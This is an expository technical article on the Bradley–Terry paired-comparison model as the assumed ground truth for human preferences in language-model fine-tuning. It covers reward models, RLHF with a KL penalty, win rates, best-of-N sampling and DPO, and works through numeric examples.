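# The Bradley–Terry model as the ground truth for human preferences in language model fine-tuning

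## How the Bradley–Terry model turns scores into preference probabilities

The Bradley–Terry model is a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each item a single number, and the probability that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their numbers. Statisticians have applied it to chess players, college sports teams, wines and academic journals. Developers of large language models apply it to people's choices between pairs of responses. They use it to convert those choices into scores, then train the language model to produce responses that score well.

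To test whether a training method works, researchers need to know what people prefer and how strongly, but collecting human judgments is slow and expensive, and the judgments are inconsistent. Researchers therefore often assume that preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly, and use it both to label the training data and to grade the trained language model. How well the results apply to real people depends on what this assumption entails.

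### The setting and the formula

To create preference data, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses, then marks the better response. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, break this process into four parts: a distribution of prompts, a source for each of the two responses, and a preference classifier, which is the function that gives the probability of each possible label. The researcher picks the prompts and the sources, but controls the preference classifier only indirectly, by choosing who supplies the labels.

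A preference classifier could be almost any function. The Bradley–Terry model is one special form. It gives response y to prompt x a score r(x,y) and sets

P(y beats y′ on prompt x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through ½ at z = 0. An older way of writing the same thing uses positive strengths, s = e^r, in place of scores:

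P(y beats y′ on prompt x) = s / (s + s′).

Dividing the top and bottom of the second expression by s gives the first.

Suppose one response has a score of 2 and the other a score of 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is 0.731, so the higher-scoring response wins about 73 times in 100. Calculating from strengths gives the same probability, since e² is 7.39, e¹ is 2.72, and 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) is 0.731. A gap of 2 gives 0.881 and a gap of 5 gives 0.993. Under the model, the score gap equals the log-odds of a win, log(p/(1−p)), so a win probability p can be converted back to a gap, and scores have a definite unit.

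### Scores plus noise

One way to derive the Bradley–Terry formula is to assume that a judge perceives each response's score with a random error added and picks the response with the higher perceived score. The formula follows if the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below t is exp(−e^(−t)).

Let s = e^r and s′ = e^(r′), where r and r′ are the scores of responses y and y′. The impression of y falls below t with probability exp(−s·e^(−t)), so its density at t is s·e^(−t)·exp(−s·e^(−t)). Response y wins when its impression exceeds that of y′. The probability of this is the integral over all t of the density times exp(−s′·e^(−t)), the probability that the impression of y′ falls below t. Substituting u = e^(−t) turns the integral into ∫ s·e^(−(s+s′)u) du from zero to infinity, which is s/(s + s′). Equivalently, the difference between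 two independent Gumbel errors has a logistic distribution, so y wins with probability σ(r − r′).

The reason for assuming Gumbel errors is less clear. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen justifications for the formula, including a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh. If a sensation is the largest of many small stimuli, its distribution approaches one of three extreme-value forms, usually the Gumbel, and all three lead to Bradley–Terry. If it is their average, its distribution approaches the normal. Neither assumption obviously describes how someone compares two paragraphs of text. Data on pairs can't establish that the errors are Gumbel, because other error distributions give the same probabilities for pairs, as Yellott showed in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*.

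The version with normal errors is the older psychological theory. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone considered an observer who repeatedly compares the same handwriting specimens or cylindrical weights and does not always give the same answer. He concluded that the impression a specimen makes "is not fixed. It fluctuates", and he defined his scale so that the fluctuations were normal. In his simplest case, where every specimen fluctuates equally, the probability that one specimen wins over another is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal function and d is the difference between their scale values.

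The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models give nearly the same probabilities in the middle of the range. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7. The probability that A beats C is then 0.778 under Bradley–Terry and 0.782 under Thurstone. The models differ more when one side nearly always wins. If both starting probabilities are 0.9 instead, Bradley–Terry gives 0.988 and Thurstone gives 0.995, so C beats A about once in 82 tries under the first model and once in 193 under the second. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, compared choosing between them to choosing between logit and probit curves in biological assays, where the practical results are much the same. He preferred his own model because statisticians had extended it further.

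Bradley also remarked that various authors had "discovered and rediscovered" the formula. The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it first, in a paper on chess tournaments that scholars date to 1928 or 1929. According to *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes* (David and Edwards, 2001), statisticians learned of Zermelo's paper only in the mid-1960s. By then, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had independently arrived at the same formula in 1952 through work on taste tests, and Lester Ford had done so in 1957. In 1959, Duncan Luce gave the formula a different kind of foundation with his choice axiom, which requires that the relative odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever other options are available. Any choice probabilities that satisfy the axiom give each option a fixed strength, and when there are only two options, they follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

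### What the formula commits one to

The formula uses only score differences, so adding the same constant to every response's score on a prompt does not change the preference probabilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states this as a formal proposition and allows a different constant for each prompt. If an answer about tax law scores 3 and a poem scores 2, the scores therefore do not show that the tax answer is better, even relative to its task. For the same reason, a score does not show whether a response is good enough to use. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) identifies this as the main problem with Bradley–Terry scores and proposes replacing them with a distribution over fixed quality grades.

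The model also makes the stronger assumption that odds, defined as p/(1−p), multiply along a chain. If A beats B with probability 0.6 (odds of 1.5) and B beats C with probability 0.7 (odds of 2.33), then A must beat C at odds of 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5, which is the probability of 0.778 above. A probability of 0.75 or 0.85 would contradict the model, as would one below one half. Ten responses to one prompt form 45 pairs, and an unrestricted preference classifier could set a separate probability for each. The Bradley–Terry model determines all 45 from nine free numbers, because one of the ten scores is fixed by the choice of the arbitrary constant.

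Under the model, usual winners cannot form a cycle either. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A has a higher score than C and usually beats it. Individual labels can still form a cycle by chance. If A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with probability 0.7 and A beats C with probability 0.778, one judgement of each pair produces a cycle nearly one time in five (9 per cent in each direction). Hamilton and colleagues note that this equal chance in both directions is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry formula. A handful of cycles in the labels is therefore no evidence against the model, and testing it takes many repeated judgements of the same pairs.

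The formula also has no term for the person choosing. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain what this implies when there are many annotators. Each response has one true score, which each annotator perceives with a personal bias. The annotator always chooses the response whose perceived score is higher, and the difference between their biases for the two responses is drawn anew from a logistic distribution for every pair. Under this interpretation, a probability of 0.7 means that 70 per cent of people would choose the response, whereas under Thurstone's it can also mean that one person would choose it 70 per cent of the time. The formula does not distinguish between the two. These assumptions also leave out lasting tastes, so an annotator who dislikes long answers today has no tendency to dislike them tomorrow.

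Thurstone thought it safe to pool a group of judges so long as the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular elements of the specimens. Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper contained a small example of such a split, which Bradley reproduces. Two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets, and each compared every pair of diets five times. The first judge chose diet 1 only once in the ten comparisons that included it, while the second chose it seven times. When the two judges' choices are pooled, the diets have 8, 12 and 10 wins, and a test shows no significant difference between the diets. But a test for disagreement between the judges gives a result that would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, and a single set of scores fitted to the pooled choices doesn't describe either judge's taste.

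### Fitting the scores

In practice we don't know the scores and have to estimate them from choices. The standard method is maximum likelihood, where we pick the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. Bradley works through an example with 372 comparisons from a taste test of four versions of a product. The fitted strengths, scaled to sum to one, are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143.

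| Pair | Comparisons | Wins for the first version | Wins under the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 140 | 28 | 24.1 |
| 1 and 3 | 54 | 15 | 17.3 |
| 1 and 4 | 57 | 23 | 24.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 63 | 46 | 43.7 |
| 2 and 4 | 58 | 47 | 45.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | – | – |

Each version's fitted wins add up to its actual total (66 for version 1), as they do in every maximum-likelihood fit of this model. Fitted and actual wins can differ for individual pairs, but here they differ by no more than chance would explain. Nobody compared versions 3 and 4, but the fitted strengths imply that version 3 would win about 62 per cent of the time. Much of the model's practical appeal is that it can fill in missing comparisons like this one, which depends entirely on the rule that odds multiply. In Bradley's long experience with food and consumer tests, the model usually fitted well. When it failed, one or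 more of the items often had a characteristic that the others lacked and that swayed the choice whenever it was present. Language model responses differ in many such characteristics.

Taste tests compare a few items many times each, but in preference data for language models, each response usually appears in only one pair. Sun and colleagues point out that N responses then yield only N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores requires a number that grows at least as fast as N log N. The solution is to compute each response's score from its features instead of estimating it separately. If the score is a weighted sum of features, fitting the Bradley–Terry model is ordinary logistic regression, with the difference between the two responses' features as the input and the label as the outcome. Statisticians were doing this by 1973. A neural network can also replace the weighted sum.

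For language models that network is itself a language model. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction. One takes a trained language model, which turns a text into a long list of internal numbers before it predicts the next word. One then adds a small linear layer that turns the numbers at the end of the response into a single output, the score. The result is a reward model. For each labelled pair the network scores both responses, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the loss

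−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score gap equals one minus the probability that the network gave to the actual choice, so pairs that it already orders correctly and confidently have little influence on further training. Developers usually train on the data for only one pass, because a large network can memorise the labels over repeated passes.

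Sun and colleagues prove that a network fitted in this way approaches the true preference probabilities as comparisons accumulate. The proof assumes that a true score exists and is sufficiently smooth, and that optimisation nearly succeeds. The researchers also argue that the exact probabilities matter less than they seem to, because picking the best of several responses with a reward model requires only the right order. That is fair for picking a response, but in the most common use of reward models, the size of a score gap also matters.

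### From scores to a trained language model

That use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Once the reward model is ready, developers train the language model to produce responses with high scores, and they charge it for moving away from the reference model, the language model as it stood before preference training. If π(y|x) is the probability that the language model produces response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability, the objective is to maximise the average over prompts of

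E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the model in training. The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over that model's own responses. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. The weight β sets the price. The reason for charging at all is that the reward model learned from a limited range of responses, and its scores for text unlike anything in that range may be badly wrong.

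In the best possible solution, π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with scores 2 and 1, and the reference model produces them equally often. The trained model then produces the better one 73 per cent of the time at β = 1, 52 per cent at β = 10, and more than 99.99 per cent at β = 0.1. Because the score gaps affect these probabilities, a reward model with the right order but the wrong gaps would produce a different language model. The arbitrary constant on each prompt has no effect, because it raises every response's score equally and cancels out. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same solution to train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

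### Win rates and what counts as ground truth

Evaluators usually grade a trained language model by its win rate, which is the probability P(y beats y₀ on x) averaged over prompts x, responses y from the model and responses y₀ from a chosen opponent, called the anchor. Zhang and Ranganath argue that only win rate and close variants of it follow from preference data without further assumptions. In practice, evaluators estimate win rate by sampling responses and counting wins.

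A model's win rate depends heavily on the anchor. Suppose 80 per cent of a model's responses have a score of 2 and the rest have a score of 1. Against an anchor whose responses always score 1, its win rate is 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 68 per cent. Against an anchor whose responses always score 3, it is 24 per cent. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the choice of anchor cannot change which response is best, because the response with the highest score has the highest win rate against every opponent. Otherwise, the best response may depend on the anchor.

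Researchers use "ground truth" for very different sources of the probabilities in this average. In some work, the researcher writes down scores, or a table of probabilities, and stipulates that they are correct. The right answer is then known exactly, so one can check whether a training method reaches it. Such a test can reveal a faulty method, but it provides no information about people.

Other work fits a reward model or another preference classifier to human comparisons, freezes it, and uses it in place of annotators to label new pairs and grade the results. This stand-in can produce any number of labels at little cost, and its preferences have at least some connection to those of real annotators. But if it is a Bradley–Terry reward model and its probabilities generate the labels, those probabilities obey the multiplication of odds and the ban on cycles by construction, regardless of how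 the original annotators chose. The experiment therefore cannot show what happens when the Bradley–Terry assumption fails.

The remaining candidate is people's actual choices, which the Bradley–Terry formula approximates. Lambert calls it "a useful approximation of human preferences". These choices are the hardest candidate to use as a standard, because nobody observes a preference probability directly. An annotator's label is a single yes or no. Even a hundred independent judgements of the same pair give an estimate of a true probability of 0.7 that is accurate only to within about nine percentage points either way. That is too coarse to distinguish the 0.778 that the model requires from 0.72 or 0.84, and most preference datasets contain only one judgement per pair.

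## Three responses with known preference probabilities

In an appendix, Zhang and Ranganath take the Bradley–Terry model as the ground truth in a case small enough to solve by hand, with one prompt and only three possible responses, a, b and c. Response a beats b with probability 0.9, and b beats c with probability 0.6. Under the model, the odds that a beats c are the product of the other two odds, 9 × 1.5 = 13.5, so a beats c with probability 13.5/14.5, or 0.931. If we set the score of c to 0, then b scores log 1.5, or 0.41, and a scores log 13.5, or 2.60.

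The reference model, which also serves as the anchor, produces a with probability 0.1, b with probability 0.5 and c with probability 0.4, so the best response, a, is also the rarest. We can calculate what each training method would produce with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so any shortfall comes from the method's objective.

### The win rate of every possible model

A response's chance of beating the anchor is its average chance of beating each response the anchor might produce, weighted by how often the anchor produces it. The anchor produces a, b and c with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Response a beats them with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.931 respectively, so its average is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.931 = 0.872. The same calculation gives 0.500 for b and 0.407 for c.

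| Response | Score | Reference probability | Against a | Against b | Against c | Against the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2.60 | 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.931 | 0.872 |
| b | 0.41 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| c | 0 | 0.4 | 0.069 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.407 |

Any language model in this environment is fully described by three probabilities, p_a, p_b and p_c, and its win rate against the reference model is 0.872p_a + 0.500p_b + 0.407p_c. The reference model gets exactly 0.5, as every model does against itself. The maximum is 0.872, which a model reaches by always producing response a.

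Even a perfect model therefore loses about one comparison in eight, either because the judge prefers the worse response or because the anchor also produces response a. Someone who did not know the underlying probabilities would think that a model with a win rate of 87 per cent could still improve.

This calculation uses only the table of probabilities, not the scores. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) makes the general point that a win rate can be estimated without assuming the Bradley–Terry model, provided that the preference probabilities for the pairs of responses that the language model and its opponent produce can be determined from the data. If repeated labels showed that a beats c with probability 0.8, which would violate the Bradley–Terry model, the same calculation would give averages of 0.82 for a and 0.42 for c.

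### Which grades respect the data

Win rate is one of many possible ways to grade a language model on preference data. Zhang and Ranganath narrow the options by asking which grades respect both the preferences and the prevalences in the process that generates the data. Here, that process consists of the single prompt, the reference model as the source of both responses, and the table of probabilities as the preference classifier.

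Respecting preferences means giving more weight to responses that are more likely to win against a given opponent on a given prompt. Respecting prevalences means weighting prompts, opponents and the model's own responses in proportion to how often they occur.

Some familiar grades fail, such as the average log-probability that a language model gives to the responses annotators preferred. Annotators sometimes prefer b or c, but a model that always produces response a gives those two probability zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the model with the highest possible win rate gets the lowest possible grade.

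Only a form of win rate passes. To see why, suppose a model produces a 30 per cent of the time and c the rest. If responses count in proportion to how often they occur, its grade must be 0.3 times the grade of a model that always produces a, plus 0.7 times the grade of one that always produces c. The same reasoning applies to the opponent's responses and to the prompts, so the grade is an average of values, one for each comparison. The condition on preferences then requires the value of a comparison to rise with the probability of winning it. The grade is therefore the average of h(P(y beats y₀ on x)), where h is some increasing function. Plain win rate is the case where h leaves the probability unchanged.

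Average reward, which RLHF maximises before the KL penalty, also belongs to this family if the Bradley–Terry model holds. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) had already defined a training objective that applies an arbitrary non-decreasing function to the preference probabilities, and worked out the case where that function is the log-odds. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of y beating y₀ are r(y) − r(y₀). Averaging over the anchor's responses gives r(y) minus the anchor's average reward, which is the same for every y. A model's average log-odds of beating the anchor is therefore its average reward minus a constant.

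In the three-response environment, the anchor's average score is 0.1 × 2.60 + 0.5 × 0.41 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.46. Subtracting this from each score gives 2.14 for a, −0.06 for b and −0.46 for c. Averaging each response's pairwise log-odds with the same weights gives the same numbers. For example, the log-odds of a are 0 against itself, 2.20 against b and 2.60 against c, and their weighted average is 0.1 × 0 + 0.5 × 2.20 + 0.4 × 2.60 = 2.14.

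### Do the conditions assume the conclusion?

The proof is so short that a reader may fairly suspect that the theorem assumes its conclusion. The condition on preferences is a weak requirement for anyone who wants to grade by preferences at all. The conclusion depends mostly on the condition on prevalences, because requiring everything to count in proportion to its frequency is close to requiring an average. Someone who cares about the variety of a model's responses, or about the worst thing it might produce, has a reason to reject that condition.

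The objection matters in practice because developers often do not show users a single random response. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N responses and return the one that a reward model scores highest. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studies win rates measured after such a procedure has been applied to both models' responses. The probability that the better of two draws is a equals 1 − (1 − p_a)², so doubling p_a does not double this probability, and the grade is no longer proportional to the model's probabilities.

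Drawing two responses and keeping the one with the higher score can reverse the ranking of two models. For example, one model always produces b, while a second produces a with probability 0.18 and c with probability 0.82. On single responses, the first model is better, winning 50 per cent of the time against the anchor, compared with 49 per cent for the second. If both models and the anchor draw twice and keep the higher-scoring response, the first model still produces b and wins 44 per cent of the time, while the second returns a with probability 0.33 and wins 51 per cent. An attacker who draws twice and keeps the worse response would reverse the ranking again, because the second model would return c on 97 per cent of attempts.

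Balashankar and colleagues found that the difference also matters in training. On datasets of conversations and summaries, their method, which accounts for the selection procedure, achieved win rates after selection that were 3 to 8 per cent better than those of leading RLHF methods.

We can answer this objection by treating the language model and the selection step together as the system under test. The grade after selection is then an ordinary average over the responses that the system returns, so both conditions hold again and the theorem applies to the responses the user receives. The theorem does not show that we should grade a single random draw, and it is no reason to ignore evidence from outside the preference data, such as whether an answer is correct.

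The theorem also doesn't determine h. Plain win rate and average reward both satisfy its conditions, but they can rank imperfect models differently. Average reward is higher for the mixture of a and c (0.47) than for always producing b (0.41), whereas plain win rate is higher for b. The rankings differ because the rare response a has a large lead, which counts for more in log-odds than in probabilities.

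An argument for win rate over average reward therefore has to come from elsewhere, and Sriraman and Block (2026) offer one in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They argue that if all our evidence about rewards comes from pairwise comparisons, it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists beyond a ranking of the responses. They add that the number of comparisons needed to estimate Bradley–Terry scores can grow exponentially with the largest score. When two responses' scores differ by 7, the weaker one wins about once in 1,100 comparisons, and distinguishing that gap from a gap of 8 takes thousands of comparisons.

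The first part of this argument is weak when the Bradley–Terry model is assumed to be true, because the gap between a and b is then a fact about the judge that anyone could measure by repeating the same comparison many times. This part is much stronger for real data with one label per pair.

Sriraman and Block also use "win rate" in a different sense, where the response with the higher true score always wins and a tie counts as half. This makes h a step function that maps probabilities above one half to 1 and those below it to 0. The values of a, b and c against the anchor become 0.95, 0.65 and 0.20, and the maximum rises from 0.872 to 0.95 although the scores are the same. Two papers that report win rates from the same scores may therefore be measuring different quantities.

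The choice of grade can affect how we judge a training or sampling method. Earlier work by Huang and colleagues concluded that best-of-N sampling is suboptimal when the goal is a high average reward. Sriraman and Block prove that it is optimal, with a well-chosen N, when the goal is a high win rate. The two results do not contradict each other, and they also rest on different assumptions about the reward model. Huang and colleagues assume that its scores are close to the true ones on average, whereas Sriraman and Block assume only that it orders most pairs correctly.

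### One optimum for every version

If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the language model can be optimised perfectly, and nothing penalises changing it, then always producing response a is the best policy for every increasing function h and every anchor. Response a has the highest score, so it has the best chance against every opponent. Applying h to the probabilities preserves their order, and so does averaging over opponents.

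The anchor changes only the maximum value, which ranges from 0.931 against an opponent that always produces c to 0.5 against one that always produces a. With many prompts, the result holds for each one separately, so their relative frequency doesn't affect the optimum either.

This argument does not require the full Bradley–Terry formula. It holds under any rule that gives a response with a higher score a better chance against every opponent, including Thurstone's model with normal errors. It fails when the response most likely to beat one opponent can be weak against another, which is possible when preferences do not follow a single score.

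The two versions of the grade share an optimum, but they can rank other models differently, as they do with the mixture of a and c and the model that always produces b, both of which are far from optimal. The choice of h could therefore affect the result of training if a language model stops improving early or can't represent the ideal response on every prompt.

### What the KL penalty changes

The KL penalty stops training short of the shared optimum, and it makes the choice of h matter even under perfect training.

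Let g(y) be the average of h over the contests between y and the anchor's responses. The objective is then E[g(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), and its solution has the same form as the RLHF solution, with g in place of the score:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(g(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for π_ref and substituting it into the KL term turns the objective into β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first part does not depend on π, and the second is greatest when π equals π*. That distribution is the target of training, the point that a perfect optimiser would reach.

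For RLHF we can use the scores in place of g, since a constant shift cancels out. At β = 1, the unnormalised weights are 0.1 × 13.5 = 1.35 for a, 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 for b and 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 for c. They sum to 2.5, so the target is (0.54, 0.30, 0.16). Its win rate is 0.54 × 0.872 + 0.30 × 0.500 + 0.16 × 0.407 ≈ 0.69.

According to a theorem in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), if the Bradley–Terry model holds, perfect training multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β), where p is the probability that the first beats the second. The reference model's odds of a over b are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The judge prefers a nine times in ten, so at β = 1 the multiplier is 9 and the odds become 1.8, which matches 0.54/0.30. At β = 2 the multiplier is only 3 and the odds become 0.6, so a perfectly trained model would still produce b more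 often than a.

The KL penalty keeps the target's average score well below the maximum. Always producing a would raise the average score to 2.60, but the penalty would be log 10, or 2.30, because a's probability would have to rise tenfold. The net value would be 0.30, compared with 0.46 for the unchanged reference model and 0.92 for the RLHF target. DPO has the same target when the Bradley–Terry model holds, although it uses a different method to reach it.

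If we instead maximise plain win rate at β = 1, the weights are 0.1 × e^0.872, 0.5 × e^0.500 and 0.4 × e^0.407. Normalising these weights gives a target of about (0.14, 0.50, 0.36), with a win rate of 0.52. Maximising win rate directly therefore produces a much lower win rate here than maximising average score. Both targets approach the same optimum as β falls, but at different speeds.

| β | RLHF target (a, b, c) | Win rate | Plain win-rate target (a, b, c) | Win rate |
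|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.266, 0.444, 0.290 | 0.572 | 0.120, 0.499, 0.381 | 0.509 |
| 1 | 0.540, 0.300, 0.160 | 0.686 | 0.144, 0.495, 0.361 | 0.520 |
| 0.5 | 0.923, 0.057, 0.020 | 0.842 | 0.202, 0.480, 0.318 | 0.546 |
| 0.1 | 1.000, 0.000, 0.000 | 0.872 | 0.863, 0.104, 0.033 | 0.818 |

Most of the difference comes from units. The gap between a and b is 2.20 in log-odds but only 0.37 in average win probability, so the same β gives the KL penalty far more relative weight in the plain version. At β = 1, the RLHF target has a KL divergence of 0.61 from the reference model, and the plain target has one of 0.01. Lowering the plain version's β to about 0.174 raises its KL divergence to 0.61 as well. Its target is then (0.537, 0.315, 0.148), nearly the same as the RLHF target, and its win rate is higher by less than 0.0002. A comparison of two objectives at the same β is little evidence of which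 is better, and a fair comparison would match them on KL divergence.

In this environment the remaining difference is tiny, but it grows when preferences are close to certain. Raising a win probability from 0.9 to 0.931 adds 0.41 to the log-odds, as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues criticise the log-odds version because a small gain near certainty counts as much as a much larger one in the middle of the range.

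Suppose a beat b with probability 0.999 instead of 0.9, while b still beat c with probability 0.6. At β = 1, the RLHF target would produce response a more than 99 per cent of the time, while the plain target would produce it about 15 per cent of the time, hardly more than before. Training towards the plain target can multiply the reference model's odds between two responses by at most e^(1/β), which is 2.72 at β = 1, because average win probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The RLHF target has no such limit because it uses log-odds, which are unbounded. If a beat b every time, the score gap would be infinite, and the RLHF target would never produce b, however large β was.

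Estimated preferences are often that certain, even though real ones may never be. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a true probability of 0.8 that is estimated as 1 because the dataset contains only a few judgements of the pair, all in the same direction. Taking the estimate literally makes the KL penalty useless. They suggest that RLHF often avoids this in practice because the reward model fits the labels imperfectly and keeps its scores finite. They propose using the plain version instead, where the penalty still has an effect.

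The plain version also has a drawback, because its target depends on the anchor. At β = 0.1, the target produces response a 87 per cent of the time if the anchor always produces a, and 81 per cent of the time if the anchor always produces c. In the log-odds version, changing the anchor only changes the constant subtracted from every score, so the target stays the same. This invariance follows from the Bradley–Terry model and disappears if the model is false.

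### Fine-tuning on the preferred responses

Supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses is a simpler method that uses no scores, opponents or penalties. Developers collect pairs of responses, discard the one that the annotator rejected in each pair, and train the language model to imitate the rest. Zhang and Ranganath prove that this method lacks the theoretical advantages of methods that optimise a form of win rate, and they give an exact formula for what it achieves.

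Suppose that both responses in each pair come from the reference model, and write w(y) for the probability that y beats a response from the reference model. The preferred response is y if y comes first and wins, or comes second and wins, so its probability is 2 · π_ref(y) · w(y). A language model that imitates the preferred responses perfectly has this distribution. Its win rate against the reference model is the average of w under it, or 2 · E[w(y)²], where y now comes from the reference model. The average of w is one half, so the average of w² is one quarter plus the variance of w. The win rate is therefore

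0.5 + 2 · Var(w(y)).

With many prompts, one calculates the variance separately for each and takes the average.

In the three-response environment, w is 0.872 for response a, 0.500 for b and 0.407 for c, so the squared distances from one half are 0.1387, 0 and 0.0087. Weighting these by 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 gives a variance of 0.0173, and the formula gives a win rate of 0.535. The distribution of the preferred response gives the same win rate. Response a is preferred with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.872 ≈ 0.174, b with probability 0.500 and c with probability 0.326, and 0.174 × 0.872 + 0.500 × 0.500 + 0.326 × 0.407 ≈ 0.535.

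The figure of 0.535 already assumes unlimited data and perfect imitation, so more labels cannot raise it. The gain comes entirely from differences in quality among the reference model's own responses. If nearly all of those responses were equally good, w would be close to one half for each, and there would be almost nothing to learn from the choice between them. In the most favourable case, the judge always prefers the same response in a given pair, and the reference model never produces the same response twice. The values of w are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, their variance is 1/12, and the win rate is two thirds, which is the highest that one round of this method can reach with any set of preferences.

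Taking the preferred response from each pair is best-of-2 sampling with a judge who sometimes picks the lower-scoring one. A selector that always kept the higher-scoring response would return a, b and c with probabilities 0.19, 0.65 and 0.16, and would win 55.6 per cent of comparisons under the same Bradley–Terry judge, about two percentage points more than fine-tuning on the noisy choices. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Garbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that best-of-n sampling is essentially equivalent to RLHF with a particular increasing transformation of the reward. A larger n moves the result further from the reference model, much as a smaller β does, but fine-tuning on one preferred response from each pair has no parameter that controls this distance.

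If annotators label new pairs drawn from the fine-tuned model, and a second round of training imitates their choices perfectly, the win rate against the original reference model rises from 0.535 to 0.586. Response a beats the average response of any model that sometimes produces b or c, so its share grows in every round, and enough rounds would bring the model arbitrarily close to always producing a.

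## Direct preference optimisation on Bradley–Terry labels

DPO aims at the same target as RLHF without a separate reward model. Its derivation assumes that the labels come from a Bradley–Terry judge, so such labels are its most favourable case. Even with them, DPO can miss the target, and its loss can be a poor measure of the language model's quality.

### Writing the score as a log-probability ratio

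Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the solution to the RLHF objective. For any score r, the best language model is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) over all possible responses to prompt x. Nobody can compute this sum for a real language model, because there are far too many possible responses. But the formula can be inverted. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

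r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so the term cancels when we substitute this expression into it:

P(y beats y′ on x) = σ(β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β log(π*(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x))).

This is a formula for the judge's preferences in terms of two language models, with no reward model and no Z(x). The optimal model π* is still unknown, so we put the model in training, π, in its place and fit it by maximum likelihood, just as we would fit a reward model. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

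−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

The quantity β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the model's implicit score for y.

We can check the algebra in the three-response environment. At β = 1 the RLHF target is (0.54, 0.30, 0.16) and the reference probabilities are (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), so the ratios of target to reference are 5.4, 0.6 and 0.4. Their logarithms are 1.69, −0.51 and −0.92. Adding log Z = log 2.5 ≈ 0.92 to each gives the judge's scores of 2.60, 0.41 and 0.

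At the start of training every implicit score is zero, so the loss on every pair is log 2, or 0.693. Each step then raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. As in reward-model training, each pair is weighted by the probability of the wrong outcome under the current scores. Rafailov and colleagues found that language models could degenerate without this weighting.

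DPO is attractive in practice because the language model does not have to generate text during training. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than RLHF and matched or outperformed it in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

Writing scores as log-probability ratios loses no generality in principle. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any score function leaves the preference probabilities unchanged and gives the log-ratio of some language model to the reference model. However, that model may have to assign an arbitrary probability to every response, which a real neural network may be unable to do.

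### A lower loss with a lower win rate

The DPO loss and the RLHF objective have the same optimum, but they can rank other models differently. Zhang and Ranganath show this in the same environment with two imperfect models, U and V. Each comparison pairs a response from the model under test with one from the reference model, so the loss and the win rate are averages over the same comparisons.

| Model | Probabilities of a, b, c | DPO loss | Win rate | KL from reference | Average score minus KL |
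|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.60, 0.07, 0.33 | 0.588 | 0.693 | 0.874 | 0.716 |
| V | 0.56, 0.43, 0.01 | 0.638 | 0.708 | 0.863 | 0.769 |

U has the lower loss, but V wins more often and stays closer to the reference model. V is also better on the RLHF objective, which the last column shows for β = 1.

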